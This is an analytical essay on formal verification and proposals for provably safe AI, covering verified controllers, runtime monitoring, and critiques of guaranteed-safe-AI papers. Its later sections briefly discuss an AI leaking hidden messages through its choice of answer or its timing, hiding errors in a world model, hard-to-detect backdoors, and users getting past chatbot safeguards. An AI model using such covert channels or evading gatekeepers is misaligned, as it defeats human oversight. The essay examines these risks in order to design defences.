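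Vempaty and colleagues show that a high verification rate does not necessarily provide a meaningful guarantee. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they reproduced an earlier system for producing verified Python code, and Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of its answers on a set of simple tasks. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted answers contained no postcondition. The verifier had confirmed properties of these answers such as termination, but had no general statement of the correct result to check them against. They blame the practice of summarising such systems with a single number, not the system itself, whose instructions never asked for postconditions.

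Their own system requires every proof to refer to a written specification, yet between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. They illustrate the cause with a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns zero passes. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem in their benchmark. About 9 per cent of the solved tasks they inspected had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poor translations. Ordinary tests therefore remain useful after a proof, because they can expose a gap between what the specification requires and what its author wanted.

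The difficulty of specifying software varies greatly with the kind of software. A compiler has a short specification, which is that the machine code must behave as the source program does. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the CompCert compiler took three person-years and the seL4 microkernel far more, since nobody can state briefly what a correct microkernel does. Network formats are also promising, because published standards already describe them. Lahiri reports that 3DGen, an AI system that turns such standards into formal descriptions, has produced verified parsers for 20 formats. Much other software has no such standard, changes over time, interacts with other programs and does several things at once. Lahiri leaves open what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

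## Verified controllers for physical systems

A proof that a car will not crash needs a world model, because the specification for the car's controller has to describe the car's motion, the road and any obstacles on it, whereas the specification for a sorting function describes only lists. For many machines the world model can be small, because only a few quantities matter and known physics relates them.

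Cyber-physical systems are machines that combine software with physical processes. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a logic for proving statements about them. In its models, software changes its commands in sudden jumps, while positions and speeds change smoothly according to differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs. Platzer's first example is a bouncing ball released at height *H*. To prove that the ball stays between the ground and *H*, the modeller must state that nobody throws it upwards, that gravity pulls it downwards and that it doesn't gain speed when it bounces. The statement is false if any of these assumptions fails.

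### Accurate without being exact

A sound over-approximation doesn't need to predict exactly when the driver ahead will brake, which no model can do. The modeller can allow the other car to brake at any moment and require the proof to hold whenever it does.

Platzer also recommends modeling the machine's own software loosely. A model can allow the car to accelerate or brake within certain limits, without describing gears, engine speed or passenger comfort. The proof then covers any controller that stays within those limits, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

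Ammann uses temperature to illustrate the difference between accuracy and exactness. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, even though the model doesn't give the exact value. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the springs had no certified limit on their error, so a real bounce might differ from every simulated one, and a proof about the simulation would not automatically hold for the robot.

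A model can also be sound but too imprecise to be useful. Omohundro gives the example of subtracting a number from itself. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the simplest form of interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated. The true answer is always 0. In a long calculation, such errors can grow until the model allows almost anything, so no safety proof succeeds, even for a safe system. Methods that track how variables depend on each other give tighter ranges but need more computation.

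Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, thinks this problem is fatal to the wider programme. He called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative. He may well be right about models of biology or human psychology, but engineers have already built sound and informative models of braking cars and climbing aircraft.

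### The simplex architecture

The most common way to use a small model with a controller that nobody can verify is the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller runs the machine in normal conditions. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- A baseline controller serves as a backup. It is simple enough to verify.
- A decision module, also verified, watches the machine and switches to the backup when necessary.

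The decision module must switch to the backup controller before the machine is in danger, because a heavy object takes time to slow down or turn. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The advanced controller may act only while the machine is certain to remain in a recoverable state until the next check.

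Engineers have used the design in pacemakers, avionics and remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (2012). The backup can do much less than the controller it replaces. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement for machine-learning controllers and presents the difference in capability as fundamental, since the backup only has to maintain or recover safety.

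### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle. A neural network drives it, and the backup is a program that only brakes. The decision module checks the car every half-second. Between checks the network may give any command, but the engine can't accelerate the car at more than 2 m/s². The brakes slow it at 5 m/s² or more.

At each check the decision module works out how much road the car needs if the network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check and the backup then takes over:

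1. In half a second the car covers at most 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m.
2. Its speed is then at most 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s.
3. Braking from 21 m/s to a standstill takes 21² ÷ (2 × 5) = 44.1 m.

The total is 54.35 m. The network can keep control until the next check if the obstacle is at least that far away; otherwise the backup must take over now. Braking immediately from 20 m/s takes 40 m, so a car 50 m from the obstacle can still stop, but it could not if the decision module waited another half-second while the network accelerated.

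The decision module repeats the calculation at every check, using the car's current speed. Whenever the network keeps control, the car will still have room to stop at the next check. By induction, a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle, however long the network drives. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so developers can retrain or replace the network without changing the proof.

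The proof does depend on the brakes, the road, the sensors and the clock. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much road each is worth:

| Assumption | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 54.35 m |
| The distance sensor may read up to 2 m too high | 56.35 m |
| The brakes take 0.2 s to start working | 58.55 m |
| A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 65.4 m |
| Checks come every second | 69.4 m |

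If the road is wet but the decision module still assumes dry-road braking and lets the network continue at 54.35 m, in the worst case the car hits the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h), even though all its software works as specified. An engineer can avoid this by assuming braking of 4 m/s² from the start, a more cautious over-approximation that requires 11 m of extra headway.

A larger margin doesn't help with every assumption. If the obstacle is an oncoming lorry that doesn't brake, no distance is enough, because stopping in front of it isn't safe. The engineer would need a different backup, such as steering off the road, and a model that includes the roadside.

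### When the backup is also unverified

Braking is easy to verify, but a good backup for a group of fast aircraft is not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify it in advance. Their design checks each plan while the machine is running:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends that command into a complete plan that should end somewhere safe. A car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in separate circles until a person intervenes.
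3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to check that the plan stays safe forever, under every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The decision module works like the gatekeeper described earlier, except that it accepts plans that pass a check rather than programs that have a proof.

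They point out that a decision module could ensure safety by rejecting every new plan, so they prove a second theorem that gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control. Its commands must always leave a way to recover, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. In a simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when flying on the networks' commands alone. With the checks in place, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern like a roundabout.

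With this approach, safety depends on the model and the speed of the checks rather than on the controllers. Mehmood and colleagues accept that their method needs an accurate model and argue that conventional control theory needs one too.

### Barrier certificates

For the car, school physics was enough to find the recoverable states. For more complicated machines, engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state and shows that the machine can't pass from the safe states to the unsafe ones. The braking car has a simple one. Let *v* be its speed and *d* its distance from the obstacle, and take

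*B* = *v*²/10 − *d*.

The first term is the distance the car needs to stop at 5 m/s², so *B* is negative or zero when there is room to stop. Checking the certificate takes three steps:

- The backup takes over only when there is room to stop, so *B* starts at zero or below.
- If the car has run into the obstacle, *d* is negative, so *B* is above zero.
- While the car brakes at 5 m/s², *v*²/10 falls at the rate *v*, and *d* falls at the same rate. *B* therefore stays constant. If the brakes are stronger, *B* falls.

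*B* can't rise from zero or below to a positive value, so the car can't hit the obstacle. The argument covers every starting speed and distance without any simulation.

Checking this function took three lines, but someone had to think of it first. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) notes that the theory of such functions is more than a century old, while general numerical methods for finding them are recent. Researchers now train neural networks to act as certificates, often together with the controller. A trained network only approximates a correct certificate, so it needs a rigorous check. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a cycle in which a network learns a candidate certificate from sample states and a logical solver then supplies the proof by checking the candidate against the whole model.

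This division of labour can save a great deal of work. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) applied it to chip designs, for which checking a certificate is also much easier than finding one. The method outperformed the best academic and commercial tools on a set of standard designs. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gave an exact condition for a common type of network to be a valid barrier certificate, so a solver can refute a bad certificate as well as confirm a good one. Refuting a certificate doesn't show the machine is unsafe, since a different certificate might work.

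A certificate can also become wrong when a robot's surroundings change. If someone leaves a skip on the robot's route, the certificate still treats that spot as safe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that repairs the certificate and controller only around the new obstacle and keeps the rest unchanged. It retrains part of the system only if smaller repairs fail. This makes updates faster, but something still has to detect the obstacle.

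### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It chooses its advice from a huge table of scores, which its designers computed in advance by optimising over a simplified model of encounters. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) investigated when that advice is safe.

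The table was too complex to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues began with the physics. For each piece of advice, they worked out the region of positions and speeds from which following it prevents a near miss, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more can comply in infinitely many ways, but one path is the lowest. If the other aircraft passes safely below that path, it passes safely below all the others. The researchers used KeYmaera X to prove that regions built in this way are safe.

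They then compared these regions with the advice stored for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. In about 15 billion cases (2.3 per cent), the advice failed their safety condition although some other advice would have passed. ACAS X can correct its advice later, and when the team allowed for one such correction, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained (at most 0.14 per cent of the total), depending on assumptions about how quickly and how strongly pilots react. Some of these may also be harmless, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

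The study found specific situations for the designers to examine, but it did not verify ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison only a thorough test, because they did not check the values that the system interpolates between stored points. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The proofs assume that the pilot obeys within a fixed delay and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

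Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the assumption about the other aircraft by modelling the encounter as a game in which it can manoeuvre independently, even in the worst possible way. They proved that a pilot who starts in the safe region always has a response that avoids a collision. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can escape a strictly more agile aircraft. The later proofs cover many more encounters, but they show only that a safe response exists, and the pilot still has to make it.

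### A neural network that doses antibiotics

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network as a controller for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic with a narrow safe range. Too little may fail to cure an infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The researchers proved that, in their model, the concentration never passes the toxic limit, however long the treatment lasts.

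Tools that verify neural networks can't prove properties over unlimited time, so the team split the problem in two. An automatic solver checked that, for any single decision, the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose never exceeds the limit. The team then used the proof assistant Rocq to prove by induction that this is enough for any number of doses. Doses are far enough apart that earlier ones are already wearing off when the next one arrives, so if the total is below the limit at that moment, it stays below.

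The model adds up the concentrations from separate doses. Sirman and colleagues regard this as an over-approximation, because the body removes the drug faster when there is more of it. But the model also treats the body as a single container and assumes that the patient swallows the drug. For severe infections, hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously, because the gut absorbs very little of it.

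The theorem also has a gap. Its total includes only the doses the controller has given. If a patient already has vancomycin in the blood, the network accounts for it for the first dose, but the formal total leaves it out from then on. The gap looks repairable, since the leftover drug also wears off, but Rocq could not have detected it. The specification sets no minimum, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of method and did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. They also note that Rocq accepts the solver's result without checking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof.

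### Why monitor a system with a guarantee?

Runtime monitoring compares a machine's behaviour with the model while the machine is operating. Hatfield-Dodds considers it an excellent idea, but argues that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

The objection would be correct if the guarantee were unconditional, but the car is guaranteed to avoid the obstacle only if the brakes, sensors and clock perform as assumed. The proof bounds *p*, the risk inside the model, by establishing what follows from those assumptions. A monitor provides evidence about whether they hold, and so about δ, the chance that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds fairly complains that the word "guarantee" suggests that δ is zero, but the objection doesn't show that either the proof or the monitor is redundant.

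Formal methods can also improve the monitors. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a tool that derives a monitor from the verified model and proves the monitor correct. As long as the machine's observed behaviour passes the monitor's checks, the safety proof applies to the real machine as well as the model. *CIPS* (2026) notes that work on monitoring usually assumes checks are instantaneous or happen at a fixed rate, and it calculates the longest delay between checks that still preserves safety.

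Monitoring has limits that more proof won't remove. A car that cruises for an hour without braking hard provides no evidence about its brakes, so the monitor may not detect a wet road until the car needs to stop. To detect it sooner, an engineer would have to add a brake test or a friction sensor. The backup is a harder problem. Its safety proof normally uses the same model, so if the monitor detects that the model is wrong, the backup takes over without a valid proof. Braking is probably still the best response on an unexpectedly wet road, but that is an engineer's judgement.

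### The bet on an unpickable lock

A verified lock has to withstand burglars, who deliberately look for gaps in the model, unlike hazards such as wet roads and worn brakes. In July 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a list of projects for provably safe AI, including a mechanical lock with a proof that no mechanical tool can pick it. Omohundro pointed out that an unskilled intruder can open many front doors by tapping a filed-down "bump key" with a mallet. He suggested separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker working at the keyhole learns nothing about the correct pattern.

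Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against it. He predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or by being pickable, and he called the project a compact crux for the overall approach. Goldhaber accepted, staking 1,000 dollars against 10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
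- If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and failed. If an attempt succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no credible attempt takes place, each man gives half his stake to a charity they both accept.

The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it in advance. An arbiter settles disputes.

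At these odds, the bet was worth taking if Goldhaber had at least about a 9 per cent chance of winning, so accepting it didn't mean he expected to win. He later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and computer security to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI progress alone might get. The deadline, the end of 2026, has not yet passed.

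If Goldhaber loses because nobody built the lock, the result will suggest that enthusiasm for provable hardware attracted little money or engineering time, and that AI did not make such designs easy enough to produce without much of either. It won't show that the lock is impossible, or count against controllers such as the car's, whose models have to account for physics but not for an inventive opponent.

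An expert who picked a verified lock would provide stronger evidence against the approach, because the method would show exactly what the model had left out. The hardest part may be defining "picking". When Omohundro and Goldhaber published their list, one reader asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro acknowledged that engineering models in general have a similar problem, since the usual assumptions about a steel beam's strength fail if an attacker can tamper with its manufacture. A lock has only a few moving parts, so if experts can't list the ways to attack one, they will find it harder to do so for a power station or a laboratory.

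## The case for guarantees over general AI

Tegmark and Omohundro base their case for guarantees over general AI on an attacker far more capable than the human lock-pickers in the bet about the lock. This attacker is an AI that surpasses the best human hackers, chemists and persuaders and can look for weak points anywhere in society, rather than in one small object. They value the training methods that companies use to make models better behaved but consider them inadequate, partly because anyone can modify an openly released model. By 2023 an anonymous hacker had turned one into "Chaos-GPT" and given it the goal of destroying humanity.

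Their paper spreads the argument over several sections. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable adversary will find any flaw it can exploit.
2. Only proven properties can withstand such an adversary.
3. One unproven route to catastrophe is enough to defeat the protection on all the others.
4. A guarantee must therefore cover every route.

In a talk soon after the paper, Tegmark set the same standard. He said that trying to avoid harm isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary, so the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

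### A missing proof and a real flaw

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that only a proof of safety is enough. By that theorem, any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from them. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, since even the largest computers have finitely many states. A powerful AI may find that way and, if malicious, would use it.

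But a proof can exist without anyone having found it. Every safe finite program has at least one proof, which is a list of every case, but nobody could write out that list for the tank controller that used 60 sensor readings. Such a program could be free of flaws even if nobody ever has a usable proof.

The conclusion also depends on the axioms. Suppose the waterworks engineer knows only that the inflow stays at or below 10 litres a minute. If the valve shuts at a reading of 90, the engineer can't prove from these assumptions that the tank won't overflow. But the tank is still safe if the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute. An adversary could exploit the lack of a proof only by raising the inflow.

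The theorem therefore doesn't show that every unproven system has a flaw. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an essay defending the 2024 paper, Omohundro made the more modest claim that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. The HACMS tests fit this claim, since the attackers found serious vulnerabilities in every original vehicle.

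### What a capable attacker changes

Testers miss flaws that attackers find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite a method for planting a backdoor in a model so that detecting it without knowing the trigger is cryptographically hard.

An intelligent attacker also weakens the usual argument for several imperfect layers of defence. If two parts each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million uses. Independence is plausible when a camera and a radar fail from wear, but much less so when somebody is searching for one trick that fools both. In the worst case, the second layer adds no protection.

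A lot still depends on what "sufficiently capable" means, because every real attacker has limited time, computing power and access. Tegmark and Omohundro accept such limits for hardware. They want the devices that check proofs to be provably safe "against specified levels of attack", and they grant that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device. The guarantee then also assumes that no attack will exceed the specified level, which a superintelligence might do.

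### Every route, but not every step

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their plan with the example of a terrorist attack. A group uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise its DNA, releases the virus from drones and spreads propaganda through automated accounts. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof at every stage, from the design program and the chips it runs on to the DNA synthesiser, the drones and the accounts.

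Their paper quotes a lock-picker's remark that security is only as good as its weakest link. In this attack, however, the terrorists are the ones who depend on every link. They must design the virus, make it and spread it, so a reliable barrier at the synthesiser would stop them even if the design program and the drones were insecure.

The remark does apply to alternative routes. A perfect synthesiser doesn't protect against a virus stolen from a laboratory freezer, an attack on nuclear weapons or an AI that persuades an official to do something disastrous. The defender needs at least one reliable barrier on each route. This requires less than a proof about everything, but somebody has to list the routes, and no proof can show that a list of real-world routes is complete.

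Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe two dangers that verified devices would not prevent. They warn that technical work won't suffice if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government. They also note that malicious people can run open models on any hardware they can get, so a rule built into new chips would not restrict older ones. Omohundro was more worried about this by early 2025, when he wrote that even small models on mobile phones might be powerful enough to cause harm.

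A guarantee fails if any route of attack stays open, but partial protection can still reduce the risk. Most attackers are not superintelligent, and closing the easy routes leaves them with harder ones.

### Verifying the AI or guarding its actions

The 2023 paper contains two designs. In one, the deployed AI is a program that carries a proof of its compliance, and is generally not a neural network. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would translate them into ordinary code that a prover can verify. Tegmark described a small demonstration in his talk. A network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool extracted its method as Python code, and the team used Dafny to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly.

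He called this a toy example, and it recovered an algorithm that children learn at school. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be a general AI, and by then it may be too late. They propose instead that a second AI extract the knowledge from the first.

In the other design, the AI can remain a black box. Secure hardware controls dangerous devices and checks each action against a formal rule before allowing it. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a "provable contract". A drone might need a proof that its flight is safe before taking off, and a data centre's chips might run only certified programs.

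Their premises support guarded devices at least as well as they support a verified AI. They write that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. If every harmful action had to pass through a guarded device, the AI's intentions wouldn't matter. But a verified AI wouldn't prevent harm from someone else's unverified one.

In a 2025 comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro agreed that proving properties of large networks such as today's language models is unlikely to be practical, and said that both papers focus on gatekeepers for this reason. That is a fair description of the 2024 paper, but it leaves out much of the 2023 paper, which also argued that the only general AI anyone deploys should consist of proof-carrying code.

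### Three scales of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of a guarantee by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Grade | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against scientists' models | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
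| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
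| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof that people can read and check |

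The grades aren't comparable between columns. Grade 5 is the highest grade for world models, but a verifier at grade 5 only runs tests. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at grade 8, 9 or 10. For a formal proof, grade 9 is enough, because people need to understand only the proof checker.

An end-to-end guarantee would also need high grades in the other two columns. Hand-written rules for limited properties (grade 3) are enough for a valve or a car's brakes. A limit on all serious harm from a general AI needs something like the comprehensive rules of grade 6, or equally broad rules that AI writes and people audit. Grade 7 covers more than safety requires. At grade 4, a neural network might define "harm", and the proof would be only as good as that definition. This is risky because a measure that usually tracks a goal can stop doing so once a system optimises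 for it (Goodhart's law).

The world model is the hardest part to bring up to standard. Engineers can build very rigorous models of controlled settings by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-built models of human users or the world economy can be accurate enough. They suggest that language models could write such world models as programs, which would reach grade 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They also suggest learning a distribution of theories from data, so that the system stays uncertain where there is little evidence. Calculating this distribution exactly is usually intractable, but approximations improve with more computation.

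They also consider deriving world models from physics, whose current laws they regard as completely accurate in certain domains. The main obstacle is the immense computation needed to build and verify such models.

The parts of a guarantee can differ in rigor, with a very rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of social effects. But rigor in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfect verifier combined with a black-box simulator produces a sound bound on what happens in the simulator, but not necessarily on what happens in the real world.

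### Where advocates accept less than certainty

Dickson, whose *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* was one of the main targets of Ammann's essay, argues that advocates want proofs of a zero per cent failure rate. Ammann replies that this overlooks weaker kinds of guarantee. A proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a temperature has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15 degrees. A proof that an estimate will approach the right bound with enough computation is weaker still, because the estimate may be wrong when the computation stops.

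Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 argument better than the 2024 framework, but their list of research problems includes proofs that the probabilities of undesirable outcomes are below specified limits. In his talk, Tegmark proposed banning general AI that lacks provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to drug regulation, which requires makers to measure how often a drug causes side effects. Regulators approve many drugs that harm a small share of patients, so this standard is much lower than making harm physically impossible.

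Other industries have become much safer without reaching certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

When there is an adversary, a probability bound must hold for the attacker's best strategy, including repeated attempts, and not just for typical use. The limited deployment periods in the 2024 framework make verification easier, because a short plan has fewer possible consequences and engineers can correct the model before renewing the deployment. But the risk still accumulates with each renewal.

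### Missing rules and missing data

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to formal rules, while the rules available for most of the physical world are simplified, approximate and uncertain. His example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Formal verification showed that its software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land or that a transistor wouldn't fail. He also argues that a proof about the real world needs detailed and complete data about starting conditions.

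Ammann answers both points with sound over-approximation. The water-tank proof didn't need the exact starting level, only that it was below 90 litres. This is a good reply for tanks and cars, but it is weaker for systems where small differences grow quickly, because a range of starting conditions soon leads to a range of outcomes too wide to be useful. Ammann herself excludes domains where chaotic dynamics dominate.

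Many of the worst scenarios depend on an AI being able to carry out complicated plans reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the more ambitious reply that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model.

This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could be dangerous by predicting a few things well and correcting its mistakes along the way, without a model that bounds everything else it might cause. A burglar only needs to predict what will happen at one window, and can try another if the first is stuck, while a guarantee for the house has to cover every window, door and visitor.

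Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time. He sees good evidence that AI can help with proofs, but he thinks modelling and specification are the hardest parts, and that only a superintelligence may be able to help with those. Ammann expects much earlier help from AI assistants that suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples. She wants people to keep control of the model, since an AI with bad intentions could hide errors in a model it built alone.

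For short programs, the *VeriContest* results support Ammann's view, since the strongest model wrote adequate specifications far more often than proofs. However, those specifications describe what small functions return, and modelling a disease or a supply chain is a very different task.

### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the 2024 framework moves the problem without solving it, because developers who can't show directly that an AI is safe must instead show that their world model matches reality. He would prefer them to work directly on which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't be a problem.

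Checking a world model can be easier than checking the AI directly. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of chess, where the rules fit on a page but a program that plays well is far more complex. If a world model is similarly simpler than the AI, people can check the model and use the verifier to check the AI, as with the braking car. But Dalrymple and colleagues say that whether the world model is simpler in a given domain is an empirical question. It seems unlikely to be simpler for a general AI dealing with a whole society.

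Even a cautious system needs a good world model. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter gave the example of a gatekeeper meant to keep out code with unknown security holes. However conservative its world model is, it must distinguish such code from safe code, or the gatekeeper will have to reject all code. Verification tools can make this distinction for some kinds of flaw, such as buffer overflows, but a general AI's outputs could do harm in many ways that nobody has formalised.

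### Human psychology

Ammann wants to contain AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter on her essay asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of that.

Ammann's essay contains part of an answer in its discussion of hidden messages. An AI that can choose among several correct solutions could use that choice to send a message to an accomplice or influence the reader. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, the choice can carry 10 bits of information. She therefore suggests requiring a proof that the solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, developers could limit the number of bits instead.

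Another commenter turned this into a model of human psychology. The commenter proposed assuming that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than *N* bits, and limiting how often they consult the AI. This avoids having to predict how people think, but nobody knows a safe value for *N*. The commenter also pointed out that an AI could leak extra information through its response time or energy use.

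The rule would severely restrict what the AI can do. A list of numbers has only one correct sorted order, but countless programs can sort it, and a business plan has no single correct version. The person who asked about psychology wanted to know what share of economically valuable work could pass such a test, which Ammann's essay doesn't estimate.

### The cost of restriction

Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it can't replace general AI. Explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers will keep using neural networks for them and will have to deal with the risks. He also thinks that building only AI tools that take no actions of their own is unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

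Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from replacing a neural network with ordinary software. They argue that neural networks are better at learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. Even if they are right, somebody has to extract the algorithm first, and success with a network that adds numbers is weak evidence that extraction will work for a system that writes essays or recognises tumours.

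Omohundro's 2025 answer does not require extraction. He saw no need to eliminate machine learning, because a powerful AI could take formal problems and return solutions with proofs, while gatekeepers prevent it from acting freely. This would also address the loop, as long as the agent can't reach any device without going through a gatekeeper.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the cost of guaranteeing safety would fall over time. Developers have to repeat safety tests for each new model, but they could reuse a specification and a verification method. The argument is most convincing for domains that change slowly, such as power grids, where developers could also reuse the world model.

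Tegmark and Omohundro would accept even a very high cost. They ask whether human survival is worth 1 trillion or 50 trillion dollars, against a world economy of 105 trillion in 2023. But a company that pays for proofs may lose customers to rivals that don't. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want global standards that prevent powerful hardware from running unproven code, which makes their argument depend on political agreement as well as mathematics.

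### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

The longest-running dispute over the 2023 paper concerns machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds understood the paper to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson argued that predicting a virus's effects would mean simulating an entire body at the molecular level.

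Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that automatically decides which sequences are safe. He assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences. The proof would show only that a rogue AI can't make the machine produce anything else.

The 2023 paper gives some support to both readings. Tegmark and Omohundro required the AI that designs molecules to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", but required only "a proof of safety" from the synthesiser. The 2024 paper, which Omohundro also signed, is closer to the critics' reading. Dalrymple and colleagues give one example of an AI that uses a model of how molecular structures cause disease to verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Elsewhere they propose a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens.

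Ammann proposed another test, for guaranteeing that a virus won't infect people. It compares each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and models whether the pair could let the virus in. She argued that this makes simulating a body unnecessary. Each comparison covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The test is deliberately too strict, so it would reject some useful gene therapies.

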